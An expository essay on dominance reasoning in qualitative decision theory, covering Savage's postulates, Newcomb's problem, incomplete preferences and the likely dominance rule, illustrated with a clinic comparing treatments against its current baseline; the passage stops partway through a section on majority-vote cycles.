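# Dominance reasoning with ordinal preferences, and its use for safe policy improvement

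## Options, states and ordinal information

Decision theory is the study of choice under uncertainty, where the result of a choice depends on facts the chooser does not know. The standard version needs a numerical probability for each way the facts might be and a numerical utility for how good each result would be. Researchers in qualitative decision theory try to do without one or both. They start from orderings (this result is better than that one, this event is likelier than that one) and study how fully these determine a ranking of the options.

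Dominance is the simplest way to get from an ordering to a choice. If one option does at least as well as another in every possible case, and better in at least one, we can prefer it without knowing any probabilities. Other dominance principles apply to more choices by using some information about likelihood. Dominance principles are also relevant to safe policy improvement, which means replacing an existing policy, such as a hospital's or a firm's current practice, only when the new one is guaranteed, either outright or with high probability, to do at least as well, or sometimes no more than a stated margin worse.

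Most work on these questions, by both supporters and critics of using numbers, relies on a framework that the American statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

### States, outcomes and acts

A state is a complete description of whatever the decision maker is uncertain about, and exactly one state is actual. An outcome is what the decision maker ends up with. S is the set of all states and X is the set of outcomes. An act, or option, is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, so f(s) is what act f brings about if s is the actual state. An event is a set of states, and it occurs when the actual state belongs to it. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (a 1999 conference paper whose online copy carries the later date), assume that both sets are finite, which Savage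 did not. With finitely many states, an act can be written as a row of outcomes, one for each state.

For example, a clinic might treat an illness with three variants that its doctors cannot tell apart when a patient arrives. The variants are the states s1, s2 and s3. The doctors think s1 is more likely than s2, and that s2 and s3 are equally likely. The possible outcomes, ranked by the clinic from best to worst, are a full recovery (A), a slow recovery (B), lasting symptoms (C) and a serious complication (D). The clinic currently gives treatment b and is considering treatments f, k and g.

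| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b (in use now) | B | B | C |
| f | A | B | C |
| k | A | C | B |
| g | A | A | D |

For decision rules that need numbers, the three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and A, B, C and D have utilities 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.

The set-up assumes that the choice of act does not affect which state is actual. If a treatment could turn one variant of the illness into another, the table would misdescribe the problem. The standard objections to dominance reasoning start from cases like this.

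Four outcomes and three states make 4³ = 64 possible acts, and the clinic can perform only a few of them, but Savage's theory requires preferences over all 64. Fargier and Perny concede that most of these acts are imaginary, but the theory relies heavily on two sorts of imaginary act. One is the constant act f_x, which gives outcome x in every state, so f_B is (B,B,B). A preference between f_x and f_y amounts to a preference between the outcomes x and y.

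For an event E, the composite act fEg gives f(s) if s is in E and g(s) otherwise. (The usual notation is fAg, but this report uses E because A is already an outcome in the clinic.) In the clinic, g{s1}b gives g's outcome in state s1 and b's outcome in the other two states, so it is (A,B,C), the same act as f.

### Preferences, complete and incomplete

The notation f ≿ g means that the decision maker regards f as at least as good as g. The decision maker is indifferent between f and g, written f ∼ g, when f ≿ g and g ≿ f. They strictly prefer f to g, written f ≻ g, when f ≿ g but not g ≿ f.

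A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of acts f and g, at least one of f ≿ g and g ≿ f holds. An incomplete relation leaves some pairs incomparable, which is different from indifference. If one of two treatments improves slightly, someone who was indifferent between them will now prefer the improved one, but someone who could not compare them may still be unable to.

Transitivity means that f ≿ g and g ≿ h together imply f ≿ h. Quasi-transitivity is weaker and requires only strict preference to be transitive. Suppose a doctor ignores a difference of one day in recovery time but cares about a difference of two or more. She is then indifferent between ten days and eleven, and between eleven and twelve, but prefers ten to twelve. Her strict preferences are transitive even though her indifference is not.

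Lehmann's *Generalized Qualitative Probability* (2014) works in Savage's style but gives up completeness, so preferences among acts can be partial, while indifference stays transitive. *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade 2013, first presented in 1997) keeps completeness and gives up transitive indifference, on the ground that transitivity naturally fails when indifference means closeness.

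### Savage's first five postulates

Savage started from a preference relation over all acts and asked what conditions it must satisfy for the decision maker to count as rational. His first five postulates are labelled P1 to P5 in much of the literature, but Fargier and Perny label them S1 to S5.

**P1, weak order.** The relation ≿ is complete and transitive. The doctor with her one-day tolerance already violates it.

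**P2, the sure-thing principle.** For every event E and all acts f, g, h and h′,

fEh ≿ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≿ gEh′.

Under P2, if two acts give the same outcomes outside E, the preference between them does not depend on what those outcomes are. The clinic's acts f and k both give A in s1. So if the clinic obeys P2, it must rank (A,B,C) and (A,C,B) in the same order as (D,B,C) and (D,C,B).

The decision maker weakly prefers f to g given an event E if fEh ≿ gEh for every h. An event E is null if fEh ∼ gEh for all f, g and h, meaning that she never cares what happens on E and acts as if it were impossible.

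**P3, a state-independent ranking of outcomes.** Write x ≿_P y when f_x ≿ f_y. For every event E that is not null and all outcomes x and y,

x ≿_P y if and only if f_x is at least as good as f_y given E.

If outcomes are described carelessly, their ranking can easily depend on the state. In the rain, holding an umbrella is better than wearing sunglasses, but in the sun it is worse. The usual fix is to describe outcomes more fully, as "dry" or "dazzled", until their ranking is the same in every state.

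**P4, likelihood independent of the prize.** Let xEy be the act that gives x if E occurs and y if it does not. For all events E and F, and all outcomes with x ≻_P y and x′ ≻_P y′,

xEy ≿ xFy if and only if x′Ey′ ≿ x′Fy′.

These acts are bets. Suppose the clinic prefers betting on s1 to betting on s2 when a successful bet gives a full recovery and a failed one gives a serious complication. Then it must also prefer betting on s1 when success gives a slow recovery and failure gives lasting symptoms. Since the size of the prize makes no difference, Savage could define likelihood from choice. E is at least as likely as F, written E ≿_L F, when xEy ≿ xFy for some x ≻_P y.

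**P5, non-triviality.** There are outcomes x and y with x ≻_P y. Without this the decision maker would have nothing to decide about.

Under these five postulates, ≿_L is a comparative probability. It is complete and transitive, S is more likely than the empty event, and no event is less likely than the empty event. It is also additive, meaning that if E overlaps neither F nor G, then F ≿_L G if and only if E∪F ≿_L E∪G. The postulates are still purely ordinal, since none of them uses numbers.

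To get numbers Savage needed more. His sixth postulate is a continuity condition: whenever f ≻ g, the decision maker can cut S into finitely many events, each so unimportant that changing f or g to any outcome you like on one of them does not upset the preference. That takes infinitely many states. (Infinite sets of outcomes call for one further, technical axiom.) The result is expected utility theory. There is exactly one probability function p, together with a utility function u, such that the decision maker ranks acts by expected utility. For finitely many states the rule takes the form

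f ≿ g if and only if Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)·u(g(s)), summing over all states s.

With the clinic's numbers, the current treatment has expected utility 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.625.

### What a ranking leaves out

An ordinal preference is a ranking of outcomes that carries no information about how much better one is than another. Any increasing transformation of a utility function preserves the ranking, so utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 would express the clinic's order A, B, C, D just as well as 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. In general, only changes of zero point and unit (replacing u by a·u + c with a > 0) also preserve the ranking of options by expected utility.

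Fargier and Perny have a small example of what goes wrong. Two states are equally plausible, and four outcomes stand in the order x1, x2, x3, x4, best first. Act v gives x1 in the first state and x4 in the second. Act w gives x2 and x3. Here are two utility functions that both respect the ranking, with the expected utilities that follow when each state has probability one half:

| Utility function | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | v = (x1, x4) | w = (x2, x3) |
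|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| u2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Act v is better under u1, and act w is better under u2. Choosing v over w improves the outcome from x2 to x1 in one state and worsens it from x3 to x4 in the other. Under u1 the gain is 0.3 and the loss is 0.1, while under u2 the gain is 0.1 and the loss is 0.3. Which act is better depends only on the sizes of this gain and loss, which the ranking does not specify.

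The example shows that a person who has only a ranking of the outcomes cannot apply expected utility without adding something to the ranking, and what she adds may determine which option comes out best. It does not show that expected utility is wrong. Someone who dreads x4 far more than she wants x1 has a good reason to choose w, and a theory that ignored that reason would serve her badly.

Rankings of likelihood have a similar gap, because ranking single states does not always determine which of two events is likelier. The clinic's doctors rank s1 above s2 and s2 level with s3. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 fit that ranking, but so do 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Compared with the event that one of the other two variants is present, s1 is equally likely under the first assignment, less likely under the second and more likely under the third.

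Expected utility also assumes commensurability, meaning that degrees of likelihood and degrees of preference can be placed on one common scale. It multiplies the two together, so a little more probability can make up for a little less utility. A rule can drop multiplication and still need this assumption. Possibilistic utility uses only the order of the numbers, but it compares grades of likelihood directly with grades of preference, and Fargier and Perny produce a similar reversal with it. To apply such a rule, the clinic would have to settle whether variant s2 is more plausible than a slow recovery is good, and it is not obvious what that question means. Fargier and Perny point out that the answer is extra information, which an analyst has to get by questioning the decision maker further.

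### Why AI researchers wanted a theory without numbers

In the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers were trying to get machines to make or recommend decisions, and much of the difficulty lay in questioning people to get the numbers needed. With A at 1 and D at 0, the clinic's 0.7 for a slow recovery means that a certain slow recovery is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of a serious complication. A doctor can rank the four outcomes in a minute, but she may have no settled view on whether her point of indifference is 70% or 85%. Dubois and colleagues start from the observation that a decision maker may be unable to describe her uncertainty by a probability distribution or to quantify her preferences.

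Brafman and Tennenholtz give two reasons for the interest in qualitative tools in *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (2022, first presented at a conference in 1996). Experts and laypeople find qualitative information easier to supply, and there is hope that simpler tools might lead to faster algorithms. They also point out that Savage had given expected utility a foundation, but hardly anyone had done the same for the qualitative rules that AI researchers were already using. In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (2022), they still say it is unclear whether such tools are adequate.

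Working without numbers also reverses Savage's problem. Savage took preferences over acts as given and derived beliefs and values from them, whereas Dubois and colleagues start with a likelihood ordering on events and a preference ordering on outcomes, and try to construct the ranking of acts. Their starting point is closer to that of a program that has interviewed an expert and must now recommend something.

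### Policies and the baseline

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every situation. For Brafman and Tennenholtz, a situation is a state of information, which is the set of states that the agent cannot rule out, and a policy picks one action for each state of information. One of their examples is a rule about wearing a sweater when the weather may be cold, fine or hot. These three states give seven states of information, so the rule has seven entries. Twenty states would give more than a million, so they look for compact descriptions of policies instead of writing out the table.

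Every policy is an act in Savage's sense, meaning a function from states to outcomes, if the states are specified in enough detail. Each state must settle everything that is uncertain, including what the decision maker would observe and how the world would respond to whatever she did. Following the policy in a given state then leads to one outcome. If the policy randomises, the state can include the result of the random draw.

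Suppose the clinic acquires a test that reveals whether a patient has variant s1, and adopts the policy of giving treatment g after a positive result and treatment b otherwise. The resulting act is g{s1}b, which is the same act as f. When comparing acts, it makes no difference whether f is a single drug or a test followed by one of two drugs.

The baseline is the policy or act now in use, and it stays in use unless someone shows that a replacement is better. In the clinic, the baseline is b. This rule favors b, because an option that ties with b or that the clinic cannot compare with b does not replace it. Under incomplete preferences, many options may be incomparable with b.

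## State-by-state dominance

Treatment f matches the clinic's baseline b for two variants of the illness and beats it for the third. The seemingly obvious conclusion that the clinic should switch to f depends on several premises, each of which can fail.

### Weak and strict dominance

Act f weakly dominates act b if f(s) is at least as good as b(s) in every state s, and better in at least one state that the decision maker has not ruled out. Act f strictly dominates b if f(s) is better than b(s) in every state. "State-by-state dominance" without further qualification means weak dominance. Game theorists apply both definitions to strategies, treating the other players' choices as the states.

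Here is how the three alternatives compare with b, which gives (B,B,C):

| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | Dominates b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = (A,B,C) | better | equal | equal | weakly |
| k = (A,C,B) | better | worse | better | no |
| g = (A,A,D) | better | better | worse | no |

Under the dominance principle, a decision maker should prefer f to b whenever f weakly dominates b. Savage's first three postulates imply this principle when there are finitely many states, because she can turn b into f one state at a time. No step makes the act worse, and at least one makes it better.

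An act is admissible relative to a menu if no other act on the menu weakly dominates it. From the menu b, f, k and g, the clinic can rule out b, and the other three are admissible. A finite menu always has at least one admissible act, but an infinite one may have none. For example, if you can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, every choice is dominated by any larger number.

Admissibility is a weak requirement. A treatment that leads to a serious complication in s1 and s2 and a full recovery in s3 would also be admissible if the clinic offered it, because no other treatment does as well in s3.

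### How often dominance decides

Suppose there are n states and no ties, and acts f and b are equally likely to be better in each state, independently of the other states. Each act has probability 2⁻ⁿ of being better in all n states, so one of them dominates the other with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. That is one in 4 for three states, one in 512 for ten and one in 524,288 for twenty. Ties make dominance somewhat more likely. If a third of the comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, the chance is about 3.5% with ten states and 0.06% with twenty.

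Real alternatives are not random, however, and a designer can build one to dominate the baseline. Suppose the clinic gives treatment g after a positive test for s1 and b otherwise. This policy has the same outcome as b in every state except s1, so the clinic only has to compare the two treatments in s1 to check that the policy dominates b. A replacement that departs from the baseline only in a few well-understood cases is much more likely to dominate it than one designed from scratch.

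### The argument and its premises

Spelled out for the clinic, the argument for choosing f runs as follows.

1. One state is actual, and it is the same state whichever treatment the clinic chooses.
2. In that state, f gives an outcome at least as good as b's, and for all the clinic knows a better one.
3. The clinic cares about the choice only because of the outcome.
4. If a chooser knows that she would rank f at least as high as b whatever the state turned out to be, and might well rank it higher, she should prefer f now.

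Premise 2 just restates that f dominates b. The other three need more care.

### When the act affects the state

A student is deciding whether to study for tomorrow's exam. She prefers passing to failing, and a free evening to studying. If the states are "pass" and "fail", taking the evening off strictly dominates studying, because in each state she gets the same exam result plus a free evening.

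The mistake is in premise 1, because studying affects which state is actual. Suppose studying raises her chance of passing from 30% to 90%, passing is worth 10 to her, and a free evening is worth 1. Then the expected utility is 9 for studying and 4 for going out.

James Joyce gives another example in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). A man offers to "protect" your parked car for $10, and people who refuse him come back to smashed windscreens. You would rather keep the $10 whether or not your windscreen is smashed, but this is no reason to refuse, because refusing causes it to be smashed.

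One repair is to let each state specify what would happen under every act. The student's states become "I would pass either way", "I would pass only if I studied" and "I would fail either way". Studying is better in the second state, so going out no longer dominates. The repair assumes there is a fact about what would have happened under the act she did not choose. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, regards this as a strong metaphysical commitment where chance is involved. If nobody flips a coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. He instead lets different acts have different sets of states, but then dominance alone cannot compare the acts.

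Newcomb's problem makes it hard to say what "affects" means in premise 1. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and a transparent box contains $1,000. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected you to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected you to take both.

In Newcomb's problem, if the states are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each state. But your choice is strong evidence about which state you are in. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000.

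Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969, saw it as a conflict between dominance and expected utility calculated from probabilities conditional on the act. He thought that dominance reasoning still applies when the link between act and state is merely statistical. In one of his cases, a man does not know which of two men is his father, one of whom carried a fatal hereditary disease that also inclines people to scholarship. The son would rather be a scholar than an athlete. Becoming an athlete would be evidence that he had not inherited the disease, but it would not change his genes, and Nozick thought it absurd to choose that life for the sake of the evidence. With some hesitation, he also favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

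Joyce is firmer. He holds that dominance applies when the act has no causal influence on the state, so you should take both boxes. Some object that people who take one box end up rich. Joyce replies that their box was already full, and that they would have been $1,000 richer had they taken both. Those who think you should take one box require the states to be statistically independent of the act as well. The two views agree on the student's case, since studying both causes and predicts a pass.

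### Choosing the partition

Whether one act dominates another can depend on how the possibilities are divided into states. In a version of another of Nozick's examples, two horses race, and the favourite has an 80% chance of winning. A bet on the outsider wins $50 or loses $5, and a bet on the favourite wins $49 or loses $6.

| | Outsider wins | Favourite wins | My bet is lucky | My bet is unlucky |
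|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on outsider | +50 | −5 | +50 | −5 |
| Bet on favourite | −6 | +49 | +49 | −6 |

If the states are the possible winners, neither bet dominates. If they are "lucky" and "unlucky", the bet on the outsider strictly dominates, although its expected gain is $6 and the other bet's is $38. In both partitions, each state determines the payoff of each bet. But premise 1 again rules out "lucky" and "unlucky", because whether my bet is lucky depends on which bet I make.

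Newcomb's problem is harder. Easwaran discusses a proposal by the philosopher Frederick Schick to use "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong" as the states. Taking one box then gives $1,000,000 or nothing, and taking both gives $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. If the predictor is equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers, these states are statistically independent of the act. But they depend causally on it, because the money is already in place and your choice settles whether the prediction was right. The states "full" and "empty" are causally but not statistically independent of the act. The dispute about which states to use therefore comes down to which kind of independence matters, and Easwaran leaves it open.

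### Describing outcomes fully

Premise 3 fails if the table leaves out something that the clinic cares about. Suppose f requires a week in hospital and b does not. The table gives both acts outcome B in s2 and outcome C in s3, but a slow recovery with a week in hospital is worse than a slow recovery at home. Once the table includes the hospital stay, f is worse than b in two states and no longer dominates it. Weak dominance is especially vulnerable to such omissions because it relies on ties, and any small omitted drawback of the dominating act turns a tie into a loss.

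Easwaran's remedy, as with the umbrella and the sunglasses, is to describe outcomes more finely. But the added detail has to reflect something that the clinic can plausibly care about for its own sake. Otherwise, a clinic that irrationally stuck with b could always claim that "a slow recovery on an unfamiliar drug" is a worse outcome, and no choice would ever violate dominance.

### Incomplete preferences and opaque sweetening

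Premise 4 looks the hardest to deny, but it is most open to challenge when preferences are incomplete. Someone may be unable to compare a career in the military (M) with one in the priesthood (P), even if one of them comes with an extra $100. She prefers M with the bonus (M+) to M, but has no preference between M+ and P, or between M and P with the bonus (P+).

Two envelopes hold the contracts. A fair coin decided which contract went into which envelope, and someone then put $100 in the right-hand one.

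| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | M | P |
| Right envelope | P+ | M+ |

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) introduced a puzzle with this structure, which philosophers now call opaque sweetening. Neither envelope dominates the other, since the two outcomes are incomparable in each state. The puzzle is whether she must still prefer the right-hand one.

The case for "yes" is that the right envelope gives her an even chance of M+ or P+, while the left gives her an even chance of M or P. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that we should compare lotteries by their chances in this way (the principle of stochastic dominance) even when some outcomes are incomparable.

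The argument for "no" draws on premise 4. She already knows that she would have no preference between the envelopes if she learned how the coin had landed, so it is hard to see why she must have one now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call the underlying principle Statewise Maximality. Under this principle, a chooser may decline to rank a gamble lower if it is certain not to give her an outcome that she ranks lower. Francis and Gustafsson reject both the principle and the argument from full information, and favor stochastic dominance.

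If the contracts in the left envelope are swapped, so that it gives P on heads and M on tails, the right envelope strictly dominates the swapped version. If she is indifferent between the swapped version and the original, she must prefer the right envelope to the original too. A defender of Statewise Maximality can answer that she is not indifferent, because however the coin lands, the two versions give careers that she cannot compare. But then she has to treat two gambles as incomparable when they offer the same chances of the same careers and differ only in which career goes with heads and which with tails. That seems harder to accept than giving up the argument from full information, though people who think that only the actual outcome matters will disagree. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops a related impossibility result: no decision theory for incomplete preferences can satisfy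 all of a handful of plausible constraints.

Weakening the dominance condition from "at least as good in every state" to "worse in no state" leads to cycles when preferences are incomplete. Let M− and P− be the careers with $100 taken away, M+ and P+ the careers with $100 added, and (x,y) the act that gives x if E occurs and y if it does not. By the weakened rule, P beats (P−,M+), which beats M, which beats (M−,P+), which beats P. A baseline comparison therefore has to establish that the new option is at least as good in each state, not just that it is no worse.

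### Negative dominance

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes that if a chooser strictly prefers one lottery to another, she strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This principle seems almost too weak to dispute. Taking the right-hand envelope is consistent with it, since M+ is better than M.

The trouble comes from a different game in Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks*. Mira values marbles and matchsticks in different ways. She likes having more of either, each additional one matters as much to her as the last, and she is neutral about risk. She has no preference between what she has and gaining four of one kind while losing two of the other. In the Hard Game, heads gives her four matchsticks and takes away two marbles, and tails gives her four marbles and takes away two matchsticks. On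 average she gains one of each, which she would happily accept for certain. Yet she prefers neither outcome to what she has, so by Negative Dominance she should not prefer the game either.

The same result follows from two weaker assumptions, so denying that averages matter when the prizes differ in two dimensions at once is not enough to avoid it. Lederman finds that denial natural, since the average discards the fact that Mira wins one good only by losing the other. The first assumption is that Mira is indifferent between a game in which only one good varies and that game's average. The second is Independence, a counterpart for lotteries of Savage's sure-thing principle. It says that she ranks two lotteries the same way after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. In the derivation below, prizes are written as (matchsticks, marbles).

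1. An even chance of (4,0) or (−4,0) is as good to Mira as no change, and so is an even chance of (0,4) or (0,−4).
2. So a roll of a four-sided die that gives her one of these four prizes is also as good as no change.
3. Improve two of the prizes, from (−4,0) to (−4,4) and from (0,−4) to (4,−4). The improved roll is better than no change.
4. Pair the prizes up. An even chance of (4,0) or (4,−4) is as good as (4,−2) for certain, and an even chance of (−4,4) or (0,4) is as good as (−2,4) for certain.
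5. So the improved roll is as good as an even chance of (4,−2) or (−2,4), which is the Hard Game.

Mira should therefore prefer the Hard Game, and this preference violates Negative Dominance. Lederman's 2023 theory keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. One reason to do so is that Mira does not care about the coin flips themselves, so nothing seems to explain why she would prefer a game when she prefers none of its prizes to any prize in the other. One can also take the conflict as evidence that rational preferences must be complete, because complete preferences satisfy Negative Dominance without conflicting with Independence.

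A defender of the Hard Game might argue that after a hundred plays Mira would almost certainly have more marbles and more matchsticks than she started with. Easwaran objects to such arguments in general, because a series of choices can be good overall even if some of the choices in it are bad. The objection is weaker against a policy that a clinic will apply to hundreds of patients, because the clinic is choosing the whole series.

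### Cyclic preferences

Someone who compares flats by size, price and location, and prefers whichever wins on two of the three, can end up preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Give her three equally likely states and these acts:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | x | y | z |
| r | y | z | x |
| t | z | x | y |

Act q strictly dominates r because it gives a better outcome in every state. In the same way, r strictly dominates t, and t strictly dominates q. But each act gives a one-third chance of each flat, so if she follows dominance, she will pay to exchange one ticket for another with the same chances.

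If cyclic preferences can be rational, this is a strong case for rejecting even strict dominance, since it is very hard to explain why she should care which label goes with which flat. Someone who finds money-pump arguments persuasive can instead keep dominance and reject cyclic preferences as irrational. In a money pump, an otherwise rational agent ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, although she knew in advance what choices she would face. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* examines whether such arguments show that rational preferences must fit expected utility theory, which rules out cycles.

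### Building a decision theory from strict dominance

Easwaran, like Dubois and colleagues, reverses Savage's procedure. He takes beliefs and values as given, begins with strict dominance as the only source of strict preference, and then adds cases in which a chooser ought to be indifferent. If she should prefer f to h and be indifferent between h and b, she should prefer f to b, so each added indifference allows dominance to rank more pairs of acts. At each stage he checks that no act is both better than another and equally as good as it, so later stages never overturn earlier preferences.

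The first kind of indifference comes from interchangeable states. In the clinic, s2 and s3 are equally likely, so swapping their outcomes, which turns f into k, should not matter. Since f weakly dominates b, the clinic should also prefer k to b, even though k does not dominate b. No such swap can make g dominate b, because g's serious complication is worse than any outcome of b.

With finitely many states, this indifference can conflict with dominance only if preferences are cyclic. If an act were better in every state than a rearrangement of itself, you could follow the rearrangement from state to state, finding a worse outcome each time, until you came back to where you started. The example with three tickets produced a conflict because its preferences were cyclic.

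With infinitely many states, weak dominance can conflict with indifference between acts that differ only by a rotation, which is why Easwaran starts from strict dominance. Suppose the states are the points on a circle, with uniform probability, and we mark one point and every point a whole number of radians from it in either direction. An act yields n units at the point n radians round and nothing elsewhere. Rotating the act by one radian either adds one unit at every marked point or subtracts one from each, depending on the direction, and changes nothing elsewhere. One of the two acts therefore weakly dominates the other, although they differ only by a rotation. Easwaran would rather give up weak dominance here than indifference to the rotation. The marked points have zero probability in total, and the conflict does not arise when there are finitely many states, all with positive probability.

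If the set of states is rich enough that any two equally likely events can be swapped, swaps and dominance together give stochastic dominance, at least for acts whose possible outcomes each have positive probability. The clinic's three states are not rich enough, because s1 is as likely as s2 and s3 together, but no rearrangement can exchange one state for two.

The second kind of indifference comes from a trade-off. If one act is better than another by some amount in one event, and worse by the same amount in an equally likely event, a chooser should be indifferent between them. With the clinic's utilities, b gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.4) and g gives (1, 1, 0). Raising b by 0.4 in s2 and lowering it by 0.4 in s3 gives (0.7, 1.1, 0). Raising that by 0.2 in s1 and lowering it by 0.2 in both s2 and s3 gives (0.9, 0.9, −0.2). This last act is exactly as good as b, and g strictly dominates it, so the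 clinic should prefer g to b.

Easwaran proves that, with numerical probabilities and utilities, trade-offs and strict dominance yield every preference of expected utility theory between acts with finite expected value. Together they also restore the preference for f over b, which strict dominance alone did not support. But a trade-off requires the sizes of gains and losses to match. A clinic with only a ranking of its four outcomes cannot check this, although it can still use the swaps. In the clinic's example, the trade-offs also involve some intermediate outcomes that are better than a full recovery or worse than a serious complication.

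## Comparing the events in which each option does better

State-by-state dominance cannot compare treatment g with the clinic's baseline b, because g is better for two variants of the illness and worse for the third. The clinic could go further by asking whether the patient is more likely to have one of the first two variants or the third. Dubois and colleagues turned this question into a general rule.

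### The likely dominance rule

For two acts f and g, let [f ≥ g] be the event that f does at least as well as g, meaning the set of states s in which f(s) ≿_P g(s). The rule is

f ≿ g if and only if [f ≥ g] ≿_L [g ≥ f].

Some papers call this the lifting rule, because it lifts an ordering of events and an ordering of outcomes to an ordering of acts. Others call it likely dominance. States in which the two acts tie belong to both events. If the likelihood order is additive, these states cancel out, and f is strictly preferred when the event in which it does better is more likely than the event in which it does worse.

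The clinic's three alternatives compare with b as follows.

| Act | Better than b in | Worse than b in | Probabilities | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = (A,B,C) | s1 | no state | 0.5 against 0 | f ≻ b |
| k = (A,C,B) | s1, s3 | s2 | 0.75 against 0.25 | k ≻ b |
| g = (A,A,D) | s1, s2 | s3 | 0.75 against 0.25 | g ≻ b |

The clinic can reach these verdicts without the numbers. Its doctors think s2 and s3 are equally likely, so s1 together with either one is more likely than the other alone. The rule ranks g above b even though, in s3, g leads to a serious complication, the worst outcome on the clinic's list.

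Any two of the three alternatives tie in s1, and each does better than the other in one of the remaining two states, so the clinic is indifferent among all three under the rule. Other comparisons need more than a ranking of single states. For example, a treatment that gave (A,C,D) would be better than b only in s1, and the doctors' ranking does not show whether s1 is more likely than s2 and s3 together.

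Likely dominance never compares a degree of likelihood with a degree of preference, so it does not require the two to be commensurable. Under expected utility, the ranking of v = (x1, x4) and w = (x2, x3) reversed with the choice of utility function. Likely dominance ranks them equally whatever the utilities are, because each act is better in one of two equally likely states.

### Ordinal invariance

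The rule looks only at which act does better in each state. Ordinal invariance is the axiom that preferences must work this way. Take two pairs of acts, f and g, and f′ and g′. Suppose that in every state f(s) stands to g(s) as f′(s) stands to g′(s): better in both pairs, worse in both, or level in both. Then

f ≿ g if and only if f′ ≿ g′.

Fargier and Perny call the axiom qualitative independence. The name "ordinal invariance" appears in later work, including *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Perny, 2003).

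Comparing (A,A,C) with (D,D,B) shows how much the axiom requires. The first act gives a full recovery instead of a serious complication in s1 and s2, and lasting symptoms instead of a slow recovery in s3. Almost any clinic would choose the first act. But g is also better than b in s1 and s2 and worse in s3, so a clinic that prefers (A,A,C) to (D,D,B) must also prefer g to b, even though g's gains are smaller and it leads to a serious complication in s3.

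The axiom also makes the other acts on the menu irrelevant, along with the names of the two acts being compared.

### Why the axiom leaves no other rule

Fargier and Perny start with a preference relation over acts that meets three conditions:

- It is reflexive, so every act is at least as good as itself.
- It is complete on constant acts, so the decision maker can compare any two outcomes.
- It satisfies Savage's P3, so her ranking of outcomes is the same given any event that is not null.

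They show that such a relation satisfies ordinal invariance if and only if it is a likely dominance rule. The rule uses the ordering of outcomes that Savage derived from constant acts and the ordering of events that he derived from bets. (Bets require one prize to be better than another, so P5 must also hold.) The result does not assume that the agent can compare every pair of acts, or that her preferences are transitive.

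Fargier and Perny omit their proofs, but the central step is short.

1. Take any acts f and g, and any outcomes with x ≻_P y.
2. Let f′ be the bet that gives x on the event [f ≥ g] and y otherwise. Let g′ be the bet that gives x on [g ≥ f] and y otherwise.
3. Where f does better than g, f′ gives x and g′ gives y. Where g does better, f′ gives y and g′ gives x. Where they tie, both bets give x.
4. The two pairs have the same pattern, so by ordinal invariance f ≿ g if and only if f′ ≿ g′.
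5. But f′ ≿ g′ is exactly what it means for [f ≥ g] to be at least as likely as [g ≥ f].

In the clinic, with A and D as the prizes, the comparison between g and b becomes a choice between (A,A,D) and (D,D,A). The first is a bet on "s1 or s2" and the second a bet on s3. If the clinic accepts ordinal invariance, its preference between these bets determines its preference between the treatments.

These five steps do not use P3, which rules out a clinic that ranks a full recovery above a slow one in general but below it given s2. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2008), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, prove a close variant without P3. They strengthen ordinal invariance so that a preference for f over g also still holds after any change that adds states in which f does at least as well as g, or removes states in which g does at least as well as f.

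Savage's postulates P2 and P4 follow from reflexivity, P3 and ordinal invariance. For P2, the sure-thing principle, the acts fEh and gEh tie outside E whatever h is, so replacing h with h′ doesn't change the events in which each act does better. For P4, a bet on E is better than a bet on F where E occurs without F, worse where F occurs without E, and equally good elsewhere, whatever the prizes are.

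If P5 also holds, the likelihood order has every property of a comparative probability, except that it need not be complete or transitive. Fargier and Perny also recover state-by-state dominance. An act that does better in every state is strictly preferred, and an act that does at least as well in every state is at least as good. If preferences are complete, an act that does at least as well in every state and better in at least one non-null state is strictly preferred.

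P1 does not follow. Nothing in the axioms makes preferences complete or transitive, and with ordinary probabilities they often fail to be transitive.

### Cycles and majority voting

In the earlier example of three flats and three tickets, the chooser had cyclic preferences among the flats. This example has the same acts q, r and t and the same equally likely states, but the chooser's preferences among outcomes are now transitive, with x better than y and y better than z.

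| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | x | y | z | r, in states 1 and 2 |
| r | y | z | x | t, in states 1 and 3 |
| t | z | x | y | q, in states 2 and 3 |

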